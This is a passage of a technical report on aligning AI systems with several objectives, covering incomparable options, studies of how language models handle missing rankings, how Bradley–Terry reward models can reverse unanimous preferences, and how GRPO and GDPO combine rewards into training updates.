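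Sen could accept this conclusion, given what Jitendranath means by "hard". Sen himself says that reasoning alone can't guide the choice among maximal options. Maximality justifies rejecting worse options but gives Sophie no reason to save one child over the other. Similarly, a developer can justify not sending D when B is available, but can't cite dominance as a reason to send B rather than C.

### Eckersley's lower bound

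Sen allows a ranking to have gaps, and Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some rankings need them. He starts from proofs in population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. In one of these proofs, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six disturbing implications. One is that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

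Such proofs build a cycle in which each population ranks above the next and the last ranks above the first. Each ranking follows from an attractive principle. Eckersley avoids the cycle by using an objective that is only a partial order, which leaves some of these comparisons uncertain. He proves that at least two must be uncertain, however long the cycle is.

The cleaning-products answers show why. Suppose reviewers make three judgements:

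- B is better than A, because A is unsafe.
- C is better than B, because it is much more harmless.
- A is better than C, because C barely helps.

If they mark only the third comparison as uncertain, the first two still imply that C is better than A, so the third isn't really uncertain. They have to mark a second comparison as uncertain, for example by keeping B above A and leaving both of C's comparisons uncertain. The same reasoning applies to a cycle of any length, because if only one comparison is uncertain, the others determine it.

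The theorem doesn't show which comparisons to loosen, and the reviewers could instead reject a judgement outright. For the cleaning question, they should probably reject the third. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to adopt one of Arrhenius's implications when people are so uncertain and divided about them. That argument is more convincing for decisions about future populations than for a chat reply. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the gaps reflect ignorance. Eckersley offers a second version that assigns probabilities to rankings (70% that one option is better, 30% that the other is), and he calls both versions uncertainty.

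Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the trained network still outputs a total order. Some systems let raters answer that they don't know or don't mind. Eckersley wants these systems to allow for a third state, in which the rater is torn between objectives that can't be traded off.

### Chang's parity and her proposal for AI

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that being torn between two options can reflect how the options themselves relate. They can be "on a par", which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. A person can then choose by committing to one of them. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she explains that committing to becoming a philosopher gives someone a reason to be a philosopher rather than a lawyer.

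Chang set out her proposal for AI in a talk in February 2025. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that developers wrongly assume that measurable stand-ins can replace values across a wide range of circumstances. She wants small systems that process judgements of value directly. In a passage that Wang quotes, she also objects that current designs make "no room for hard choices". She proposes building systems that recognise hard choices and present them to people. She told Cherwell that this would be expensive but is necessary for alignment. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a government-funded project that is developing the idea.

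In the running example, such a system would show B and C to a reviewer and would also need to record what the reviewer's answer meant. If the reviewer commits the company to being as useful as safety allows, similar cases should later go the same way, but if the reviewer merely picks B, the choice doesn't decide later cases. Wang points out that behaviour alone can't distinguish these. A person who travels to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it through deliberation. Ordinary comparison data record all three as the same preference, so the reviewer would need a way to report which it was.

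Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) object that fully autonomous robots can't make commitments of this kind. The objection doesn't apply to Chang's proposal, in which a person makes the commitment, but it does limit where the proposal can work. A developer can adopt the procedure without believing in parity, because flagging a close case and recording the answer also makes sense if the problem is ignorance about which output is better. It is more doubtful that alignment requires recognising hard choices. Wang notes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without requiring it to detect the hard ones.

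### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers face two problems. One, the Identification Problem, is that they can't tell incommensurable options from equal or clearly ranked ones. A weighted sum either ranks or ties every pair. The Pareto frontier keeps B, C and E but doesn't show which pairs among them are incommensurable. Uncertainty measures don't help either. If a policy gives B and C equal probability, the two might be equal or incommensurable, or the policy might be uncertain.

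Language models complicate the argument because, in Wang's view, a model asked for a verdict acts as a decision-maker with none of its own objectives at stake. It might learn to label choices that people find hard. Wang doubts that this is practical, since few people reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and the few experts who can would not be representative.

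Wang's own suggested repair shows that the limit comes from the design. An agent could contain several reward models with different weights, each standing for one permissible way to balance the objectives. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Here are the three safe undominated answers under three weights on helpfulness:

| Output | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
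|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| C | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| E | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

C beats E under all three weights, so the ensemble ranks a pair that dominance leaves incomparable. It flags B against C and B against E as hard. It also passes the small-improvement test, because the weights still give different winners between B and C when B's helpfulness rises to 6.1. B would beat C under all three weights only if its helpfulness rose above 9.

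Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested it. Its verdicts depend on the range of weights. Without the model at 0.6, C wins outright and no choice among the three needs flagging. Wang's own objection to uncertainty measures also applies to the ensemble. If the weights are the developer's guesses at one true weight, disagreement between the models reflects ignorance of that weight. It indicates incommensurability only if the developer has decided that every weight in the range is permissible.

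The second difficulty is the Resolution Problem. An agent that has flagged a hard choice can still only pick arbitrarily, whereas a person can deliberate and come to prefer one option. Wang thinks an agent would need to modify its own objectives to do the same. That would be risky in the example. Among all five answers, C wins at a weight of 0.5 and A wins at 0.6, so if the agent changed the weight slightly, it could select the most harmful answer unless the safety threshold were outside its control. For an assistant, it seems better to leave such changes to the developer than to solve the Resolution Problem.

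### Repeated choices

An agent that may pick either of two incomparable outputs can end up with a worse output after several choices. Suppose an assistant keeps one draft and may replace it with any revision that the draft doesn't dominate. It starts with B. A is incomparable with B, so the assistant may switch to A. D is less helpful than A but more harmless, so those two are also incomparable, and the assistant may switch to D. Both switches were permitted, but B dominates D, so the assistant now has a draft that is worse on both objectives than the one it started with.

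Laitinen and Sahlgren think this kind of failure of transitivity is a special problem for robots that follow Chang's theory. But ordinary incomparability isn't transitive either, so the problem arises whether or not we accept parity.

The safety threshold would block this path because A fails it. It wouldn't block the path from C to B to H, the earlier answer at (2, 8), because all three pass. Each step on that path is between incomparable answers, but C dominates H.

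A familiar repair is never to take an option that is worse than one given up earlier. An option counts as given up if the system held it and exchanged it, or was offered it and declined. The rule works as follows:

1. Keep a list of the options given up so far.
2. Reject a new option if the current one, or anything on the list, dominates it.
3. Accept the new option if it dominates the current one.
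4. Otherwise choose either, and add the one not chosen to the list.

After moving from B to A, the assistant has B on its list, so it rejects D. It can never end up with an output that something on the list dominates. The rule also never forces a bad move, because the assistant may keep its current option unless a better one arrives.

This method requires the assistant to remember earlier options. An assistant that began with A may accept D, while one that reached A from B may not, so the current draft doesn't by itself determine what the assistant may do. The assistant doesn't have to store its whole history, however. If one listed option dominates another, the assistant can delete the dominated one, because the remaining option rules out everything the deleted one did. With two objectives scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and one entry for each score vector, the list never exceeds 11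 entries, since no two can share a helpfulness score. With three objectives it can reach 91, and with continuous scores there is no fixed limit. The assistant must also keep the list between sessions, and a developer who retrains the reward model has to rescore every entry.

An assistant can use less memory by storing the range of weights consistent with its past moves, which takes only two numbers when there are two objectives. Moving from B to A fits a weighted sum only if helpfulness has a weight of at least 1/2, while moving from A to D requires a weight of at most 1/3, so an assistant that had moved from B to A would refuse D. But this method treats an arbitrary pick as a lasting preference. It also can't represent a reviewer who chooses B over both A and C, because no weight fits both choices.

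### Asking, keeping a default or choosing at random

Eckersley lists several things an agent could do when its objective doesn't determine which action is best, including asking for human supervision, doing nothing, choosing randomly and searching for a clearly better action. He considers none of them ideal. Their faults differ, so the choice among them should depend on the situation.

Asking a person to decide suits rare, serious decisions, but it requires a system that can recognize the hard cases, and it fails when there is no time to ask. Wang observes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to a person would defeat its purpose and create new dangers. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that it is sometimes good for no person to be responsible for a machine's decision, and he counts this as an advantage of autonomous machines.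 That may be a reason not to make a doctor choose between two patients, but developers are still responsible for the rule they install.

Keeping a default means moving only to an output that dominates the current one. This needs no list, because each new output is better than all the earlier ones. However, the final output then depends almost entirely on the starting point. A system that starts with E, a refusal with a harmlessness of 10, stays there because no other output dominates it, and one that starts with B stays with B. "Do nothing" is also a default, and for an assistant it usually amounts to E.

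Choosing at random avoids favouring the starting point. It is acceptable between B and C, but between A and C it would send a harmful answer half the time, so the safety check has to come first. Random choices also give different users different answers to the same question, and a system that makes many of them needs the list of rejected options. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but not for deciding what Sartre's student should do.

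For routine requests, a fixed default chosen in advance from the safe outputs seems the most sensible of the three options. It uses few resources and is repeatable, and people can inspect and criticise it. A person should decide serious cases when there is time.

### Do language models notice missing rankings?

All of this assumes that something in the system detects when a ranking is missing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models detect this. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B lists of preferences, some with ties or gaps, and asked each type of question 30 times. The questions were about an item's rank, whether one item was preferred to another, or how many people preferred it. Only some questions of each type had an answer.

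When the prompt gave no hint that a question might be unanswerable, the models did far worse on the unanswerable ones, with accuracy near zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was simply absent from a list and largest for comparisons, where a model has to work out that nothing settles the matter. Hosseini and colleagues also tried two other formats:

| Prompt format | Effect on unanswerable questions |
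|---|---|
| Open question | far less accurate than on answerable ones |
| Open question ending "if known" | some improvement, depending on the task |
| Multiple choice with a "not enough information" option | the largest improvements |

On questions about partial orders, the multiple-choice format helped Gemini detect missing rankings but led Claude to choose "not enough information" even when an answer existed.

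In a task that closely resembles comparing score vectors, four models compared two bundles of items, neither of which matched the other item by item. On almost every such pair, all four favoured the bundle with the single most preferred item, even when the other bundle had 20 items to its one. Nobody had asked for this strict priority, and only a few responses flagged it as an assumption. When allowed to write code, the models built the same assumption into their programs and were wrong every time.

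In another task, the models had to decide whether a chain of stated preferences linked two items. When no chain existed, Claude and Gemini tended to rank the items anyway, for example by counting each item's wins in the stated comparisons, or to reject the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and declared linked items incomparable. A high score on unanswerable questions can therefore reflect a tendency to answer "incomparable".

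The study also included problems that might have no solution, such as pairing people off under strict stability conditions. Allowing the models to answer that no solution existed made them catch more impossible cases but also miss solutions that did exist. When they chose wrongly from a list, they nearly always picked an option that met a weaker version of the condition. Picking an undominated output when asked for the best one would be a similar mistake.

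Newer models may do better. But a short program can recognise when stated preferences don't settle a question, which makes this easier than recognising incommensurable values. A developer who wants to know whether B dominates C should compute it from the scores rather than ask a language model.

### Several orderings in one model

A language model's own choices may not fit a single ranking either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels to control for bias.

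The choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking plus random noise can produce some cycles, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the choices. Under a single noisy ranking, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The models broke this condition more often than chance would explain, even when wording and order were held fixed.

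Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model in which each choice comes from one of up to five rankings. They measured the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads across several rankings.

| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
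| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – |

In the human data on moral dilemmas, the largest component (59%) favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B matched only the first component. When Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture usually predicted those choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives and small or absent for jokes, although five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ranking for jokes.

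The highest counts are less reliable because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Chawla and colleagues also note that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

Wang's ensemble uses disagreement between rankings to detect hard choices, but rankings can also disagree because of a model's errors about options that have a correct order. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, though Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The experiment also forced a choice every time, so it didn't test whether any of the models would have called two options incomparable if allowed to.

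## Reward models that contradict a unanimous comparison

The rules described so far start from a separate score for each objective. Many developers instead pool all their comparisons to train one reward model, which gives each output a single score. That training settles every trade-off before anyone applies a selection rule. The learned reward can also score a dominated output above the output that dominates it, which a weighted sum with positive weights cannot do.

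### The Bradley–Terry model and loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the probability that a rater prefers output x to output y as

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely, which means minimising a loss that adds up

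log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner)))

over all comparisons. A winner that is ahead by 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, a tie adds 0.69, and a winner that is behind by 2 adds 2.13. If a share p of raters prefers x to y, and nothing else affects the two scores, the loss is lowest when x leads by log(p/(1 − p)).

A single score ranks or ties every pair, so it cannot represent incomparable answers. In the cleaning-products example, B is at (6, 5) and C is at (3, 9). If half the raters judge by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, each answer wins half the time, and the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0. The gap would also be 0 if the answers were equally good and the raters guessed. If 60% of the raters judge by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness, B leads by 0.41, as it would if B were slightly better on both objectives and 60% of the raters chose it.

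Pooled comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer B to A, two-thirds prefer C to B, and two-thirds prefer A to C. Fitting each pair on its own would require a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08. But as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out, score differences around any three outputs add up to zero. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair. A more detailed representation of the outputs wouldn't help, because each output would still get a single score.

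### Principles as voters

Ranking or tying two incomparable outputs is defensible, but reversing a pair on which every objective agrees is much harder to defend. Researchers have used social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to study when this happens. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that compares outputs. If every voter prefers x to y, then x dominates y, and the reward should score x higher. The papers call this requirement Pareto optimality, but its older name, unanimity, is clearer here because this report already uses "Pareto optimal" for undominated outputs.

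The voters can also be people, but people are rarely unanimous. If each rater independently picks the better of two outputs 90% of the time, five raters all pick it 59% of the time and fifty raters 0.5% of the time. Unanimity applies to many more pairs when the voters are two or three principles.

Most of the results concern linear rewards. An embedding represents each output as a vector x, and the reward is the dot product θ·x, where θ is a vector of learned weights. Each voter has a vector v and prefers x to y if v·x is greater than v·y. A standard reward model fits this description if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer. Developers usually train the whole model, so the results apply to practice only indirectly.

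### Two voters and six candidates

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) first proved that training can break unanimity in this setting. Its example starts with three outputs at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of the voters, say two-thirds, ranks them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each output scores about 0.47 higher than the next. The weights θ = (0.47, 0) produce these gaps, so the reward with the lowest loss ignores the second coordinate.

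Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each output. The copies of the first two lie a small distance ε to the left of the originals. The copy of the third lies ε to the left and a fraction δ of ε up. The majority cares enough about the second coordinate to prefer this copy to its original. The minority also prefers it, because it is further left. But when ε is small, the copies hardly change the best reward, which still falls to the left and barely rises upward. It therefore scores the third output above its copy, although every voter prefers the copy.

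Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a correctable error in the published proof's value of θ. The proof gives the majority the vector (1, 1), but a voter with that vector would prefer the original to the copy. The argument works if the majority instead weights the second coordinate more than 1/δ times as heavily as the first, because it then prefers the copy.

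The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the hinge and exponential losses, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another standard loss doesn't avoid the problem. The same example violates a second axiom, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the axiom requires the learned reward to produce that ranking.

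### One voter and a length limit

Hollender and Kraiczy give a simpler example that shows the cause. It has one voter with the vector (ε, 1) and three outputs, unrelated to answers A, B and C: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter scores a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and so prefers c to b.

Now require θ to have length 1, so that θ = (cos φ, sin φ) for some angle φ. The loss has one term for each comparison, in the order a over b, a over c, and c over b:

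L(φ) = log(1 + e^(−cos φ)) + log(1 + e^(−1.1 cos φ + 0.1 sin φ)) + log(1 + e^(0.1 cos φ − 0.1 sin φ))

The minimum, found numerically, is at φ ≈ 0.055 radians, or about 3 degrees, which gives θ ≈ (0.998, 0.055). The learned scores are 0.998 for a, 0 for b and −0.094 for c, so b outscores c even though the only voter prefers c to b.

The voter's own vector, shortened to length 1, ranks all three outputs correctly but has a higher loss:

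| Comparison | Loss with the learned θ (0.998, 0.055) | Loss with the voter's direction (0.447, 0.894) |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| a over c | 0.289 | 0.512 |
| c over b | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total | 1.344 | 1.677 |

Ranking b and c in the wrong order adds 0.07 to the loss, but pointing θ almost straight at a reduces the loss on the other two comparisons by 0.40. Output a is at least 1 unit from both b and c, which are only 0.14 apart, so their order has little effect on the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length of θ to a budget that training spends where it reduces the loss most.

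Allowing a longer θ fixes this example. Once the comparisons with a contribute almost no loss, most of the remaining loss comes from comparing c and b, and training turns θ to order them correctly. This happens when the allowed length exceeds about 4.3, or about 7.5 if δ is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Whatever the limit on length, two outputs that are close enough together can still end up in the wrong order.

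### Disagreement as a length limit

Ge and colleagues' example sets no limit on the length of θ, but disagreement between voters can limit it. If some voters prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, the loss includes both log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and log(1 + eᵍ), where g is the gap between the scores of x and y. One of these terms grows without limit as the gap widens in either direction, so the gap that minimizes the loss is finite. When the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, they limit θ in every direction.

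Hollender and Kraiczy's smallest example of this kind has four outputs. Its two coordinates can be read as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two-thirds of the votes go by helpfulness alone and one-third by harmlessness alone. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the positions and the learned scores are as follows, where δ is a very small positive number:

| Output | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Learned score |
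|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | δ | δ | about −2δ |
| R | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| S | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.88 |

Q is better than P on both objectives, so both voters prefer it, yet it gets the lower score. The learned reward is approximately −(helpfulness + harmlessness), so it has the wrong sign on both objectives. A bug caused the similar sign error in the GPT-2 experiment, but here the code is correct and training has found the true minimum of the loss.

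The trade-off among the other outputs causes this. Most votes favour S over R and R over P, and the loss is lowest when R leads P by 0.52 and S leads R by 0.36. Since R and S are less harmless than P, a reward can produce these gaps by penalising harmlessness, and the penalty on helpfulness makes the gaps exactly the right size. A reward for helpfulness alone would fit nearly as well. Only the comparison of P and Q provides evidence that harmlessness is good when nothing else is lost, and these two outputs are too similar for it to affect the result much.

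With R and S where they are, the reversal happens only when P and Q are extremely similar, with δ below about 0.013. For any larger gap, the comparison between P and Q is informative enough to put them in the right order. But outputs with similar embeddings can still differ greatly in harm. Two recipes for a cleaning solution might differ by one word, and if that word names the wrong chemical, one of the recipes could be dangerous.

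### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that two kinds of reward richer than a linear one can also contradict a unanimous comparison. The first is a polynomial in the coordinates. For any fixed degree k, there is a set of k(k + 1) + 2 outputs and three voters for which the best polynomial ranks a pair of outputs opposite to all three voters. That is 4 outputs for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proof places the outputs so that only one polynomial of that degree can produce the ideal scores, and that polynomial ranks the unanimous pair in the wrong order.

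The second kind is a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two units, unanimity can fail under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The construction that shows this uses 27 outputs for two hidden units and 1,683 for ten.

Neither theorem shows that a larger model does worse on the same data. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any given set of outputs, but that polynomial can fail on a larger set. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

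### Unrestricted scores and the Borda count

Unanimity is safe if the reward can give each output any score at all and every voter compares every pair. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each output x satisfies

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ (share of voters who prefer x to y)

where both sums run over all the other outputs y. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for x, and the right side is the number x actually gets from an average voter. An output with more wins therefore gets a higher score. This is the ranking produced by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. If every voter prefers x to y, then x beats everything that y beats and also beats y, so x has more wins and a higher score.

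Here are the five cleaning-products answers with equal weight on the two voters:

| Output | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.41 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

B comes first, which is impossible under any weighted sum of the original scores. But the result depends on which answers are in the comparison set. Without D, all four remaining answers tie. If the set instead contains two slightly worse copies of A, A beats both copies on both objectives and comes first, even though it fails the safety threshold. Hollender and Kraiczy cite work by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that reweights the loss so that copies don't have this effect.

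Ge and colleagues credit the link between Bradley–Terry and Borda to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who studied annotators with differences that the data don't record. Suppose 60% of annotators judge by helpfulness and 40% by harmlessness, and nobody records who used which standard. A comes first on 60% of the ballots, but B beats more alternatives per ballot on average (2.6 to 2.4), so the reward model ranks B first. B is the safer choice here, but its score doesn't show that the annotators applied different standards.

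The guarantee also depends on complete comparisons. Suppose the raters who compare B with C choose B 5 times out of 10. A different group, which cares more about helpfulness, compares D with C and chooses D 9 times out of 10. One rater compares B with D and chooses B. With C's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B and 1.53 for D. The model ranks the dominated answer D above B, although the only direct comparison favoured B and the scores were unrestricted.

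Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can also produce any ranking of the outputs if the number of outputs is at most one more than the number of embedding coordinates and the outputs lie in general position. But they note that in practice the outputs far outnumber the coordinates.

### How often it happens

The theorems prove that a reward model can reverse a unanimous comparison, but they rely on examples built for that purpose. They don't show how often a reward model trained on ordinary data does so. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and none of the three papers tests a deployed reward model.

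Nasipuri and colleagues made the closest measurement, using a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a debate topic. They took 500 questions at a time, represented the 2,000 statements with frozen 768-dimensional embeddings, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. This reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed.

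That figure doesn't carry over directly to deployed models. Nasipuri and colleagues describe no held-out test set, so the figure seems to measure errors on the same comparisons used for fitting. They also stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps and kept every weight in θ between −1 and 1. Because of that limit on θ, some of the reversals may come from the set-up rather than from disagreement among the raters. The reward did worse with fewer coordinates. On sets of 100 questions, it reversed 14.9% of unanimous pairs with 25 coordinates and 5.7% with 100.

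A developer with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, like those in *Safe RLHF*, could take held-out pairs in which one answer won on both and count how often the single reward scored the other answer higher. Some of these reversals would come from noisy labels or limited data, which also affect rewards that combine the objectives correctly.

### Better comparison data

One remedy is to change the data while keeping the usual loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared outputs all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The result also requires at least two voters to have different directions. It covers every pair of outputs in the embedding space, including those nobody compared.

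Both conditions matter. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claimed that uniform coverage of the embedding space was enough. The later version adds a counterexample with evenly spread directions but unequal lengths. The authors completed its proof with help from GPT-6 and checked it themselves.

A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the one-voter example, this turns θ to just over 45 degrees, so c moves ahead of b, but only by about 0.0002. The margin is small because two of the three comparisons still point in nearly the same direction.

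Spreading the directions evenly takes more work. It may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many a developer would need. Whether the directions are evenly spread also depends on the embedding, since stretching one coordinate changes which data count as uniform. A more modest step would be to add pairs in which one answer is clearly better on every objective, such as B and D. The four-output example lacks such a pair, and a larger gap between P and Q would have fixed it, though this is not a general guarantee.

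### Other ways to combine the votes

Ge and colleagues keep the linear reward but replace the loss. They first try a loss that penalises the reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. This satisfies the majority axiom but can still violate unanimity. They prove that unanimity can also fail under every other linear rule that depends only on which output the majority prefers in each pair.

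Their solution is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An output's Copeland score is the number of other outputs that it beats by majority vote. The rule works as follows:

1. Consider only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous pair.
2. Put first the output with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first.
3. Fill each later position in the same way, keeping the earlier positions fixed.

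The rule satisfies both axioms, but it may require solving a number of linear programs proportional to the square of the number of outputs. It also requires a record of which pairs are unanimous, which pooled data may not include. It assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each voter's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs, the rule returns nothing.

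Satisfying the majority axiom can also make the outcome less safe. If helpfulness has 60% of the weight in the cleaning-products example, it decides every pair, so A beats every other answer and comes first. The Borda ranking, which violates the axiom, puts B first. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that the axiom is desirable when there are two principles. The reward would have to switch completely from one principle to the other as the first one's weight fell from just above 50% to just below, whereas unanimity requires no such switch.

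### Imposing the axioms

Nasipuri and colleagues require the reward to satisfy the axioms and measure how far it must depart from a linear reward to do so. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each output's score:

r(x) = θ·x + s(x)

A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair in the right order by a fixed margin, along with every majority pair that can be kept without a cycle. For example, suppose three outputs have a single coordinate, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, but with θ = 1, adding slack of 1.001 to the middle output's score puts it first. Unlike Ge and colleagues' rule, the program has a solution for any set of voter preferences.

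Its main cost is that the slack exists only for outputs in the comparison data. A new output gets just the linear part of the reward, which may still break the axioms. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each pair that the linear part fails to put in the right order by the margin. Nasipuri and colleagues evaluated the linear part alone, using all 768 coordinates:

| Linear reward | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
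|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Most of the improvement is on pairs where the raters disagreed. On unanimous pairs, the advantage over Bradley–Terry did not persist with smaller embeddings. Nasipuri and colleagues tested eight settings with 25 to 500 coordinates, and in five of them Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the version with the penalty. A method that guarantees unanimity in theory can therefore violate it more often than Bradley–Terry once its corrections are removed.

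### Keeping the objectives separate

A weighted sum of separate scores with positive weights never reverses a unanimous pair. Conversely, in the linear setting, if the voters agree on at least one direction, a reward that respects every possible unanimous preference must be a weighted sum of the voters' vectors with no negative weights. The learned reward in the four-output example reverses a unanimous pair because it puts a weight of about −1 on each objective.

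A developer can therefore avoid the failure by training one reward model per objective and choosing the weights, instead of letting pooled comparisons determine them. This requires separate labels for each objective. Each reward model can still misjudge its objective, and someone has to decide how policy training should use several rewards at once.

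## How policy training turns several rewards into one update

Even when each objective has its own reward model, the training algorithm has to turn each score vector into a single advantage. Most proposed methods for doing this make the harmful answer A more likely when applied to the cleaning-products answers. This happens even when the scores are correct, so it is a separate problem from reward models learning to rank a pair in the wrong order.

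### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs for one prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each output on every objective and add up its scores, with weights if the developer has set any.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each output's total.
4. Divide the result by the group's spread, which is the standard deviation of the totals.

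The result is the output's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the output if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token in an output shares the same advantage, so the update pushes a useful warning and a dangerous recipe in the same answer in the same direction. Clipping limits each update. With a common setting, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the policy sampled the token, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it is 20% lower.

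Here are the five answers with equal weights. The totals average 10.6 and have a spread of about 1.02.

| Output | Total | Minus the average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.4 | +0.39 |
| B | 11 | 0.4 | +0.39 |
| C | 12 | 1.4 | +1.37 |
| D | 9 | −1.6 | −1.57 |
| E | 10 | −0.6 | −0.59 |

GRPO reinforces A and B equally, because their rewards add up to the same total (9 + 2 and 6 + 5 are both 11). It also makes the unsafe output A more likely and the safe refusal E less likely.

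Changing the weights doesn't put B first, because GRPO keeps the outputs in order of their weighted sums. Unlike selection, though, training can reinforce more than one output, because any output with an above-average weighted sum gets a positive advantage.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards first loses information. Suppose a group has two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output passes both checks and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If one passes a single check and the other passes neither, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases, although the difference between the totals is twice as large in the first.

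Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), subtracts the average and divides by the spread separately for each reward, then adds the results. The two cases now give ±2 and ±1. Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the spread, so their figures are ±1.41 and ±0.71. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

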